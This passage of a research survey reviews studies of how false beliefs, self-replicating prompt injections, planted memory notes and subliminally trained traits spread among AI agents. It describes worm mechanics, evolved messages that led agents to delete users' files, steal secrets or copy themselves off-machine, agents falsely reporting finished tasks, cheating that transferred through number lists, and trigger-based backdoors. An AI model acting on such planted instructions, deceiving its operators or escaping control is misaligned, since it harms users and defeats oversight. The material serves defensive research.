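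The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts did. This was true of 12 of the 13 models when the counts were shown, and of all 13 when the list was sorted. On average, showing the counts moved recommendations about nine times as far from independent judgment as it had in an earlier experiment with people, or about four times as far with a sorted list. The comparison is rough because the people listened to the songs, while the models only read the lyrics.

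Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level on sorted lists. More capable models also generally herded less. De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite within three model families, where the larger model tended to follow the majority more, although the effect was strong in only one family. They had turned reasoning off or to a minimum and asked only for an opinion, which may explain the difference.

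Agents can give up their own evidence even when only two are talking. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, put a four-legged robot and a humanoid in a simulated house, where each could see only the parts it had explored. One task began with moving a kettle from the kitchen to the entryway. The robot immediately and falsely reported that it had done this, while the humanoid reported that it couldn't find the kettle. The humanoid then accepted the robot's claim. By then the robot was reporting that it didn't know where the kettle was, but the humanoid told it that this step was already complete, and the robot agreed.

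The robot's own mistake had come back to it as apparent confirmation from somebody else. Later the humanoid reported fetching the kettle from the entryway and putting it on a chair, although the simulation never contained a kettle. The same pair completed 83% of this task when they worked without talking and none of it when they talked.

In the study's main comparison, talking cut the rate at which both agents chose the same action at once from 94% to under 2%. But the share of tasks they completed fell from 71% to 53%, and the overlap between their beliefs about the house fell from 0.92 to 0.51, where 1 means complete agreement. (The paper gives these completion rates for 80 episodes, but they don't correspond to whole numbers out of 80, so the real sample size is unclear.) Part of the lost overlap was harmless, because agents that divide up a house see different things. The rest came from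 messages about objects that neither agent had seen. These objects made up about two thirds of all those mentioned, and when the researchers excluded them, talking brought the agents' beliefs closer together. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so newer agents may invent fewer objects.

### How groups come to remember something false

Agents with persistent memory can carry a mistake into later work. Two studies of this use the term "Mandela effect", the name for a false memory shared by many people. In both studies, the researchers planted the first falsehood, so the results are evidence about how honest agents accept and repeat errors, not about how often errors arise.

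In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a conversation in which other agents supported the same wrong answer. GPT-5 got 17.6% wrong alone, 36.0% after the other agents simply agreed on the wrong answer, and 41.6% after they played roles, such as an expert who endorses the answer and a doubter who comes to accept it. Every model did worse after either kind of conversation.

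The researchers then had the conversation summarised and asked the questions again with only the summary as background. GPT-5 abandoned 27.4% of its correct answers after hearing from the simple group, but only 3.0% when it worked from the summary. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 53.3% and 49.4%. Whether an error lasts depends heavily on the model. The paper's long-term results for the role-playing groups are less useful because they contradict each other. The paper reports that GPT-5 lost only 1.7% of its correct answers, which would put its error rate at 19% at most, but it also reports an error rate of 39.3%.

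*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how such errors spread through a group. Each group had five honest agents and one that promoted an invented claim. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a small simulated web. An honest agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find and use as evidence.

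When Yu and colleagues asked ten models about the 540 claims directly, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in a group, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 35%, GPT-5.5 50% and Qwen3-32B 94%. In a test with two small models, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point after the promoter stopped at the end of round five. Its articles were still online, and the honest agents still had their memories. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents never published anything, so the promoter's own messages and articles may have been enough.

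The planted claims came from an agent instructed to deceive. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests a case closer to an honest mistake. It gave some agents in a debate a false passage as "extra information" and told none of them to mislead the others. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, exposed agents may retain and relay the misinformation, depending on who is in the group and how it reaches decisions.

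Xu and colleagues tested two defences that change only the prompt. Cognitive anchoring instructs an agent to settle on an answer from its own knowledge first and to justify any change. Source scrutiny instructs it to examine how the others are trying to persuade it and to treat unnaturally neat agreement as a warning sign. After exposure to the simple group, GPT-4o abandoned 46.0% of its correct answers with no defence, 26.5% with source scrutiny and 17.8% with anchoring.

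Anchoring works only if the agent already knows the answer. Yu and colleagues' claims were about invented things, so the agents had no relevant knowledge. Reminding them to think independently and judge the evidence reduced acceptance only from 84.4% to 79.7%. Agents would likewise have no prior knowledge of a newly discovered flaw in Tool X. Correcting the specific claim worked better. Acceptance fell to 57.1% after articles refuting it appeared on the simulated web, and to 27.8% after every honest agent received a correction. But whoever writes the correction has to know the truth, and a mistaken correction might spread just as well.

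Training an agent to resist its peers can also make it ignore good advice. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model only on examples of resisting false stories. When the rest of the group then gave it the right answer, it got wrong 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced that share to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most of the false stories.

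### Does the structure of a team contain errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team on tasks such as financial analysis, web research and software repair. It covers tests of 260 combinations of model, task and structure.

| Structure | Who communicates | Error amplification | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 1.0 | 46.6% |
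| Independent | Nobody; software joins the outputs | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator with agents, plus some peers | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralized | Orchestrator with each agent | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The amplification figures use the text that the agents produced to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not count wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also compared how often teams and single agents failed, and found a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent agents never talked to each other, so errors spreading between them can't explain the figure of 17.2. It fits better with nobody checking their work before the software combined it. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict team performance.

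A later study, *From Spark to Fire* (2026), seems to disagree about central coordination. In its experiments, errors spread quickly throughout teams that communicated through a hub and built up more slowly in decentralized ones. The paper models an error like an infection. It spreads if agents pick it up from their contacts faster than they drop it, so a more densely connected team needs more correction to keep it from growing.

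The two results are compatible if a hub's effect depends on whether it checks what it passes on. An orchestrator that compares its agents' answers can stop a mistake, but one that accepts the mistake will pass it to every agent. Changing which agents can message each other may also do little if they share another source of information. For most models in Yu and colleagues' groups, acceptance ended up similar regardless of which agents could message each other, perhaps because all the agents could search the same web.

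### When the mistake is a rule

If Tool X doesn't leak passwords, an agent that uses it may notice that the claim is wrong. A mistaken instruction to refuse to use Tool X is harder to correct, because agents that obey it never use the tool and so never produce evidence that it is safe.

A rule can also lose its conditions as agents repeat it. "Don't use Tool X until version 2.2 is out" may become "don't use Tool X", and agents then keep following the ban after the flaw that prompted it is fixed. Agents are more likely to discover that a rule allows too much than that it forbids too much, but possibly only through the harm it causes. For example, if agents tell each other that they can delete old logs without asking, they may not learn that this is wrong until somebody needs the logs.

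In the cascade model, each agent has a test that is right more often than not. Many rules have no such test, so an agent without instructions from its principal has little to go by except what the other agents do. Sometimes this is a good guide. If every agent names its files the same way, a newcomer should probably do so too, since the point of a naming convention is that everyone follows it. But an agent that sees twenty others avoiding Tool X can't tell whether they have a good reason or are copying each other. To find out, one of them would have to test the tool or ask the owner whether the ban still makes sense.

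## How does a planted message spread from agent to agent?

A false claim about Tool X can spread because honest agents repeat it. Someone who wants the claim to spread can also add an instruction to pass it on. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and security researchers now also use the word for text that gets AI agents to copy it.

For a planted message to spread, an agent has to read it, accept it and pass it on. Usually the agent also has to store the message, because otherwise it can pass it on only until its context ends. An agent that saves the message in a file it reads at the start of every session, as Ash did with the link to its tampered constitution, can keep passing it on indefinitely.

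### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes a message. A simple estimate is

R = contacts × chance of acceptance × chance of relay

Contacts are the agents that would read whatever the affected agent sent them. The chance of relay is the chance that the affected agent sends the message to a given contact, which depends partly on whether it stored the message. The chance of acceptance is the chance that a contact becomes affected after reading the message.

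Suppose an affected agent has 20 contacts and a 40% chance of sending the message to each, and each reader has a 10% chance of accepting it. On average, eight agents read the message and 0.8 accept it, so R is 0.8. The next round adds 0.64 agents, the one after that 0.51, and so on. The spread stops after affecting an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. If better wording doubles acceptance to 20%, R becomes 1.6 and the spread grows each round, with the tenth adding about 110 agents.

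Even with an R of 1.6, a message can die out early by chance. If each relay and each acceptance is independent, this happens about a third of the time. If instead 40% of agents send the message to all their contacts and the rest send it to nobody, R is still 1.6, but the message dies out almost three-quarters of the time. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the next will fail.

Defences work by lowering one of the three factors. The table starts from the growing case, with an R of 1.6, and uses invented effects to show the arithmetic.

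| Defence | Factor it lowers | Example | New R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let each agent message fewer others | Contacts | 20 to 10 | 0.8 |
| Train or warn agents to reject planted instructions | Acceptance | 20% to 5% | 0.4 |
| Check notes before an agent stores them | Relay | 40% to 20% | 0.8 |
| Require approval for outgoing messages | Relay | 40% to 10% | 0.4 |

A defence doesn't have to protect every agent. In the same example, R falls below 1 once more than 37.5% of agents are immune, as long as they are evenly mixed with the others.

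An average can mislead when agents differ, though. Suppose each affected coding agent passes a message to an average of 0.7 other coding agents and 0.4 email agents, and each affected email agent passes it to 0.7 other email agents and 0.4 coding agents. The message would die out in a test of either group alone, but it spreads when the groups are connected because each affected agent then passes it to 1.1 others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar case in which the combined figure is 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside contact and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381. The inputs to both figures are also assumptions, not measurements.

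### The worms of 2024

Researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built an early AI worm called Morris II. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reports that they tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* describes a version that spread by email. The recipient's email assistant stored the poisoned email in a database. When the assistant later drafted a reply, it retrieved the email as background and copied its instructions into the reply, which carried them to the next recipient. The email software stored messages as part of its normal operation, so the attacker didn't have to persuade the assistant to remember anything.

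In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied how a planted message spreads through conversation. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents, with one compromised agent in each town. Every turn, the agents paired off at random and talked. The message took an average of 4.7 turns to reach every agent in a town of 10, and about 11 turns in a town of 50.

The number of affected agents roughly followed a logistic curve. If I of the N agents are affected, the number of new cases is proportional to I × (1 − I/N). At first, affected agents talk almost entirely to unaffected ones, so growth is close to exponential. Growth slows as affected agents increasingly talk to each other.

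This happened only when the agents retrieved the message from memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them. GPT-4o usually rated the planted message's importance at about 2 out of 10, and the message stopped spreading after three turns. A version that manipulated the rating scored 10 and spread through the whole town.

Lee and Tiwari also tested tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so the receiver can tell it from a user's request. Tagging alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%. An agent that knows a message came from a peer may still follow it. But tagging worked well alongside other measures. When special symbols alone marked text from other agents, 76% of attacks succeeded, but none did when tags were added. The researchers wrote these attacks by hand and caution that automatically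 generated ones might do better.

### A coding team with one infected member

The messages in *Prompt Infection* made agents drop their own tasks and copy text. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and pass on through ordinary persuasion. In their first experiment, six agents shared a workspace and worked on coding tasks for 30 turns each. They could message each other privately. Five were normal agents, each with its own memory file. The sixth started with instructions that gave it a belief and a drive to spread it, and it could only send private messages.

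The beliefs were love of whales, advocacy for AI welfare, the global dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. It is hard to guess which wording will spread, so the researchers used an evolutionary search. A language model rewrote a pool of starting instructions, or seeds, and they scored each seed by how well its belief spread in trial runs. The best seeds became the basis for the next generation, and a search typically ran for nine generations.

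At the end of each run, the normal agents received an alert that their context was about to disappear, and they had one last turn to write down what mattered to them. A judging model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning that its notes clearly advocated the belief. This score measures what an agent recorded, not what it would do in its next session.

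Benign beliefs spread among agents running on nearly every model. In one run, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 left their tasks to write code for translating whale sounds. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted this belief wrote scripts to keep their slogans in place and discussed "purging" teammates that had not joined. More serious actions were rare, though in one of 20 trials an agent tried to change its machine's cloud settings.

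The original infected agent did much of this spreading itself. When the researchers let it message only one teammate, which could then message the rest, few agents became infected. Usually the teammate adopted the idea but did not persuade the others. One agent persuading five others directly may therefore be closer to advertising than to contagion, because sustained spread requires the newly persuaded agents to persuade others too.

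### A chain of agents that forget

In each session of the second experiment, the software connected an infected agent to a fresh one and gave each ten turns. It then wiped both agents' contexts, so the idea survived in the fresh agent only if that agent had written it to a file. As in OpenClaw, each agent could edit its own identity file, which the software inserted into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. Newly infected agents then met the next batch of fresh ones.

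Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an idea will tend to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that a meeting passes the idea on. This is the same condition as R being greater than 1, with acceptance and relay combined into p.

Most ideologies changed as they spread. A message about American technological dominance became one about the agents' processor type and operating system. In another chain, a stance on AI rights faded, leaving only a practice in which each agent chose to treat the next as a real mind and asked it to do the same. The infection rate did not fall as the ideology weakened. The search eventually found versions that kept their content better, mainly because they included a request to copy them word for word.

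The researchers also evolved messages that got agents to advertise a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly alter how they saved code, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread through both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at rates that stayed fairly steady from one agent to the next.

The paper records whether the sender or the receiver caused each failure, so the results for these messages can be split into relay and acceptance.

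| Where the sender kept the message | Sender passed it on | Receiver then accepted | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in the first agent | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| Identity file | 77% | 71% | 55% |
| Another file | 32% | about 54% | 17% |

An agent with the message in its identity file infected about one in two of the agents it met, while an agent with it in another file infected about one in six. Most of the difference arose because agents that had to open a file to find the message passed it on less often, since they often missed it or ignored its instructions. Preventing agents from editing their own identity files could therefore slow the spread considerably. The table may overstate the benefit, because agents that kept the message out of their identity files may have been less convinced by it to begin with.

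### Resistant models and a short warning

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages. Even when the researchers planted one in its identity file, it refused to spread the message, deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so capability alone doesn't reliably predict resistance.

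Harmful messages generally spread less well than benign ones, but this depends on the model recognising the harm. No harmful ideology spread through Claude Haiku 4.5 in the chain, yet the same model deleted users' files when the message presented this as tidying up after a previous user. A message designed to steal secrets did not spread at all with Haiku but spread to some extent with Gemini 3 Flash.

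Agents with no task or defined identity were the easiest to infect. Having a task helped mostly by distracting infected agents, which continued their leftover work instead of passing the message on. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers told them they were meeting others through a social network.

The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the identity file. It warned that some agents carried ideas that spread themselves, and it told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. The paragraph stopped the action messages completely. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its files. The researchers then ran the evolutionary search against agents with the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 messages, none had spread beyond one hop.

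The warning works because all these messages contain an obvious request to spread them. But an honest alert that Tool X leaks passwords may need to include the same request so that other agents hear about it. An agent that follows the warning literally would refuse to pass on either kind of message, so the warning might also stop some genuine safety alerts from spreading through the network.

### Is the risk as limited as it looks?

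Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. A working message takes effort to create and often fails on another model. Attackers may also have easier options. In many teams, compromising one agent gives an attacker access to the shared machine, and on a public site an attacker can post the same message many times.

Their evidence from Moltbook supports this. They searched posts up to March 2026 and found about 2,000, by roughly 400 authors, that looked like attempts to start something self-spreading. In the most prominent case, seven synchronised accounts wrote most of the posts. A few other agents joined in, but activity soon stopped once the seven stopped posting. One mock religion continued a little longer after its main promoter slowed down, though human interest may explain that. The search relied on keywords, so it would have missed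 a subtle message. In a separate test, they built a small copy of Moltbook and tried to evolve messages that could spread through its posts, but failed, partly because unrelated posts diluted the message and partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages.

The experiments may overstate how much planted messages would spread in ordinary use. The researchers selected the most infectious messages they could find, and the software connected the agents automatically. The agents in the chain usually had nothing else to do, and they could rewrite their own standing instructions. In ordinary use, agents would have more work and less time to talk, and some would be unable to edit their standing instructions.

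But the experiments may also understate what a determined attacker could achieve. The search didn't use known jailbreaks, and it concentrated on messages that openly ask to be spread. After the main search failed to spread the file-deleting message through Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model that could read the results and revise its attempts found a way. Agents in real networks may also have far more than a handful of contacts. Once many agents carry a message, cleaning them one at a time may not work, because the remaining carriers can reinfect the clean ones.

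Developers have made models less likely to accept planted instructions. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its models. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. By July 2026, GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time, according to The Hacker News (2026). If every agent accepted planted messages at that rate and passed on every one it accepted, each affected agent would need 2,000 readers for R to reach 1.

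That calculation understates the risk, because 0.05% is an average over many attacks and an attacker would spread the one that works best. One class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and below 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. At a 10% success rate, ten readers would be enough for the message to compromise one more agent on average.

### Worms in working software

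GPT-Red also found prompt injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes attacks that got an agent to perform a harmful task and to reproduce the attack in an email, a file or a chat message. The attacks took place in simulation, against agents running on GPT-5.5 and on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI's examples show that one agent will relay such an attack, but they don't show a chain of infected agents, so they give no value for R. OpenAI has since started training its models to resist self-copying attacks.

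A similar attack worked in a commercial product, Microsoft Copilot for Word. In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) reports that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document where Copilot could read them but people could not see them. When someone used the document as a source, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new document. The instructions spread only when a person reuses a document that contains them. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, but two attempted fixes failed. After 144 days, Måløy published the finding but not the text of the attack.

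In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) removed the need for human action after the first message. They tested three open-source agent frameworks in which agents wake up on a schedule and read a file of pending work. An attacker's message got an agent to write instructions into that file. When the agent next woke up, it read the file and posted the instructions to a shared channel, where another agent picked them up. The message spread three hops within each framework and crossed from one framework to another without adaptation.

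Zha and Wang then removed permissions in one framework. An infected agent without permission to send messages kept the instructions but could not pass them on, while removing only the permission to write files stopped the agent from keeping the instructions but not from spreading them. Removing both permissions stopped the agent from keeping or spreading the instructions, but also from doing its normal work.

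These tests show that a planted message can spread between frameworks, but three hops are too few to tell whether it would keep spreading. The paper gives detailed results for only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed the instructions every time. Both are much older than the current leading models.

The paper argues that stored text becomes dangerous when an agent rereads it, because by then the text looks like part of the agent's own plans. Its proposed defence tracks which files contain text from untrusted sources. An agent can't load such a file while it has the power to take high-risk actions, such as messaging other agents or changing its memory. If it has to read something untrusted, such as an incoming email, it loses those powers until a process outside the model clears it.

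Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules if the software catches every relevant read and labels everything derived from untrusted text. The defence blocked all their attacks in the one framework they tested. But the rules apply equally to useful information. An agent that read a peer's genuine warning about Tool X could not save or forward it until something outside the model had cleared it.

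### Goals that one session leaves for the next

An agent can also plant a message for its own successors. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, using 11 models and 20 scenarios. Each test had two sessions. In the first, the agent's system prompt made it misaligned, but it lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to act on its goal. In the second, an agent with a neutral system prompt started an unrelated task and read whatever the first agent had left in memory. A test succeeded if the first agent recorded the goal and the second carried it out.

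In one scenario, the first agent thinks a team's wiki folder is a prompt-injection risk and should be deleted. It has no permission to delete anything, so it leaves a note. The next agent's job is to save some code changes to the project's history. It reads the note, finds the folder and deletes the only copy of the team's operating guides.

Runs succeeded 58% of the time when the first agent's prompt stated an explicit goal, and 18% of the time when it described only the agent's values and outlook. For values-only prompts, the rate ranged from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No agent took the harmful action in control runs without a misaligned prompt. Das and colleagues searched for the most effective prompt for each model and scenario, so the results show that this can happen but don't measure how often it would happen in normal use.

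Every later session that loads the memory is exposed to a note like this, so agents don't need to pass it on. The researchers ran ten tests in which up to 100 unrelated sessions came between the two agents. In eight of these, the memory grew substantially, and in five of the eight the note still worked almost every time at the end. This setup favoured the note, since the sessions in between could add to the memory but not delete from it. Even so, one session stopped a note from working by adding a warning that the note was malicious.

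Notes also passed from weaker models to stronger ones. In a scenario about an agent copying itself to an outside machine, GPT-5.6 Sol copied itself in one of eight runs when it had written the note, and in five of eight when the much smaller GPT-5 Mini had written it. This suggests that a model that rarely leaves such notes may still act on one from another model.

To test a defence, Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each note and block any that looked adversarial. In a comparison of 156 combinations of scenario and model, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 71% to 34%. Across all the scenarios, the defence worked better against plainly harmful goals, where the success rate fell from 48% to 14%, than against subtler ones, where it fell from 68% to 40%.

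The auditor failed more often on subtler goals because it saw only the text of the note. In a note, a bad goal can look like an ordinary policy or a lesson from experience. As with the warning about Tool X, the auditor can't tell from the wording alone whether the wiki folder is a risk. Checking where the note came from isn't enough either, because a trusted agent wrote it in an authorised session.

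Removing the memory tool helped more, but 11% of runs still succeeded. The first agents wrote their goals into ordinary files in 74% of sessions, and the main obstacle was that the second agent had to come across the file and open it. Operators can't simply block every such route, because agents need to store information to do useful work.

Das and colleagues conclude that an agent should not let text direct its actions merely because an earlier agent stored it. They suggest training agents to treat inherited instructions as claims to reconsider, and having software check whether the current task justifies an action before the agent takes it. In the wiki scenario, such a check could have stopped the second agent without anyone judging the note, because committing code did not require deleting the folder.

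## Can misaligned behaviour pass between systems when no message states it?

Worms and planted notes have to contain words that an agent can follow, so a careful reader can look for those words. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025, involves no such words and happens during training, when a model's weights change. There is also some evidence that models influence each other in unstated ways through conversation alone, but researchers have measured this only while the conversation was still in the model's context.

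The basic experiment on subliminal learning has four steps.

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it in its system prompt that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a "student" on these lists, which means training a finished model a little further. The student is a copy of the original model, without the prompt about owls.
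4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

According to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), the student in the original study chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without this training. Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, and some of the students' answers called for violence or crime, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) takes its headline from one of these answers.

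### How can numbers carry a love of owls?

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it to love owls also slightly changes the numbers it writes. For example, a model might have only two weights, a and b, where its liking for owls is a − b and the number it writes is a + 2b. If training a teacher to love owls raises a by 1 and lowers b by 1, its liking for owls rises by 2 and the number it writes falls by 1.

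A student with the same starting weights now learns to copy the teacher's number, which means lowering its own by 1. The smallest change that does this lowers a by 0.2 and b by 0.4. It also raises the student's liking for owls by 0.2, a tenth of the teacher's gain, although owls played no part in the student's training. In a different model, liking for owls might be a + b. Learning the same number would then lower the student's liking for owls by 0.6.

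Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let δ be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then shift by about Jδ. If a student with the same starting weights takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by

ηJᵀJδ

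where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative and is positive whenever the teacher's outputs have shifted. So the student moves towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, the student's move strengthens that trait too.

The proof covers only the first step from a shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps, which start from the student's new weights, are not guaranteed to continue in the same direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher that has changed more gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change.

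Experiments support the idea that accidental links between weights carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights. This should create more such links, and the student picked up the teacher's traits more readily.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the effect in the language models it studied came from a single direction in the models' activations, the numbers that make up their internal state. Telling the teacher to love owls works much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its activations. The student learns to add a similar vector. When the researchers undid the student's change along that direction, more than half of its new preference disappeared. This also helps explain why some traits don't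 transfer. A steering vector could not make their Qwen model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn to favour those animals either.

### When does the transfer fail?

Transfer is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Owls* that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original study. Blank and colleagues think this is because different models represent the same concept differently, as in the two-weight example.

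Using a different model does not fully prevent this, though. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers varied questions instead of continuing number lists. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the same work, in which a teacher model's sentiment about a subject passed to other model families through ordinary instructions and answers. Ordinary text may carry faint hints that any model can pick up, while hints in number lists may depend more on the quirks of one model.

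Transfer also depends on the training method. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which uses less computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

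Nief and colleagues' students often showed the trait only in a familiar setting. In one test, the system prompt during training called the student ChatGPT. The student's answers mentioned wolves up to 97.9% of the time with that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time with the standard Qwen prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. The instability also makes the trait harder to detect, because a test under the wrong prompt would miss it.

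A student can also learn the teacher's topic without its attitude. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat lovers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat haters in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. With the colour crimson, the attitude transferred too. Students named it as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. If safety-related traits sometimes transfer without the attitude, as with cats, a teacher with strict instructions to avoid something could make its student more interested in it.

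### From owls to unsafe behaviour

Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, tested whether more complicated behaviour could pass through number lists. In one experiment, models played a chess engine that they could beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. The researchers used a steering vector to make a teacher model try to cheat in every game, then had it write 100,000 number lists. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating vector.

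Another teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names, although the student's training data contained neither names nor French. A hidden rule that applies only after a trigger is called a backdoor. A safety test that doesn't include the trigger would miss it.

In both cases the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone. A version of the French experiment that used only the text took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000. Text alone was also enough to strengthen a skill the student already had. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it was trained on 11,000 answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that was good at counting them.

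Agents often learn from records of other agents' work. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher agent with an unsafe preference for one kind of action carried out safe tasks that didn't require that action. The researchers removed explicit traces of the preference with keyword filters and trained a student agent on the remaining records, but the student still acquired the preference. So a company that trains a cheaper agent on an older agent's successful jobs may also copy habits that weren't visible in those jobs.

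Scores alone can pass on a trait. In reinforcement learning, a student writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used judge models that had a trait. The student acquired the trait in 17 of 48 experimental designs, including some in which it wrote only numbers. The judge sent the student only scores, so there was no text from the judge to inspect.

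*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou et al., 2026) studies what happens when a model trains on another model's self-descriptions. The researchers began with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad or odd data makes a model misbehave much more widely. They trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular opinions about art, and it became misaligned on unrelated tests. Its average misalignment score was 0.49, compared with 0.03 for the original model.

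The researchers then asked the misaligned model about itself and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on its answers. The new model was slightly more misaligned overall than the one it had learned from. It did worse on tests of what it would do as an agent, such as whether it would disable monitoring or frame a colleague, but better on tests of what it said. Fine-tuning on the original GPT-4.1's descriptions of itself did not have this effect.

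This evidence comes from one model and one set of training data. The researchers also describe no filter that removed misaligned remarks from the self-descriptions, so the transfer may not have been entirely unstated. Still, the result suggests a practical risk that developers might collect agents' reports about themselves for study and later train on them without thinking of them as harmful.

### Can conversation alone do the same?

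Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether a hidden bias could spread between agents without any training. They told a small Qwen model from 2024 to love each of the 1,000 three-digit numbers in turn, looking for numbers that also changed its favourite animal. Telling it to love 613, for example, made it favour lions. They then set up a chain of six agents, each talking to the next, and told the first to love such a number and share its enthusiasm. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned lions, then asked each agent for its favourite animal with the messages still in its context.

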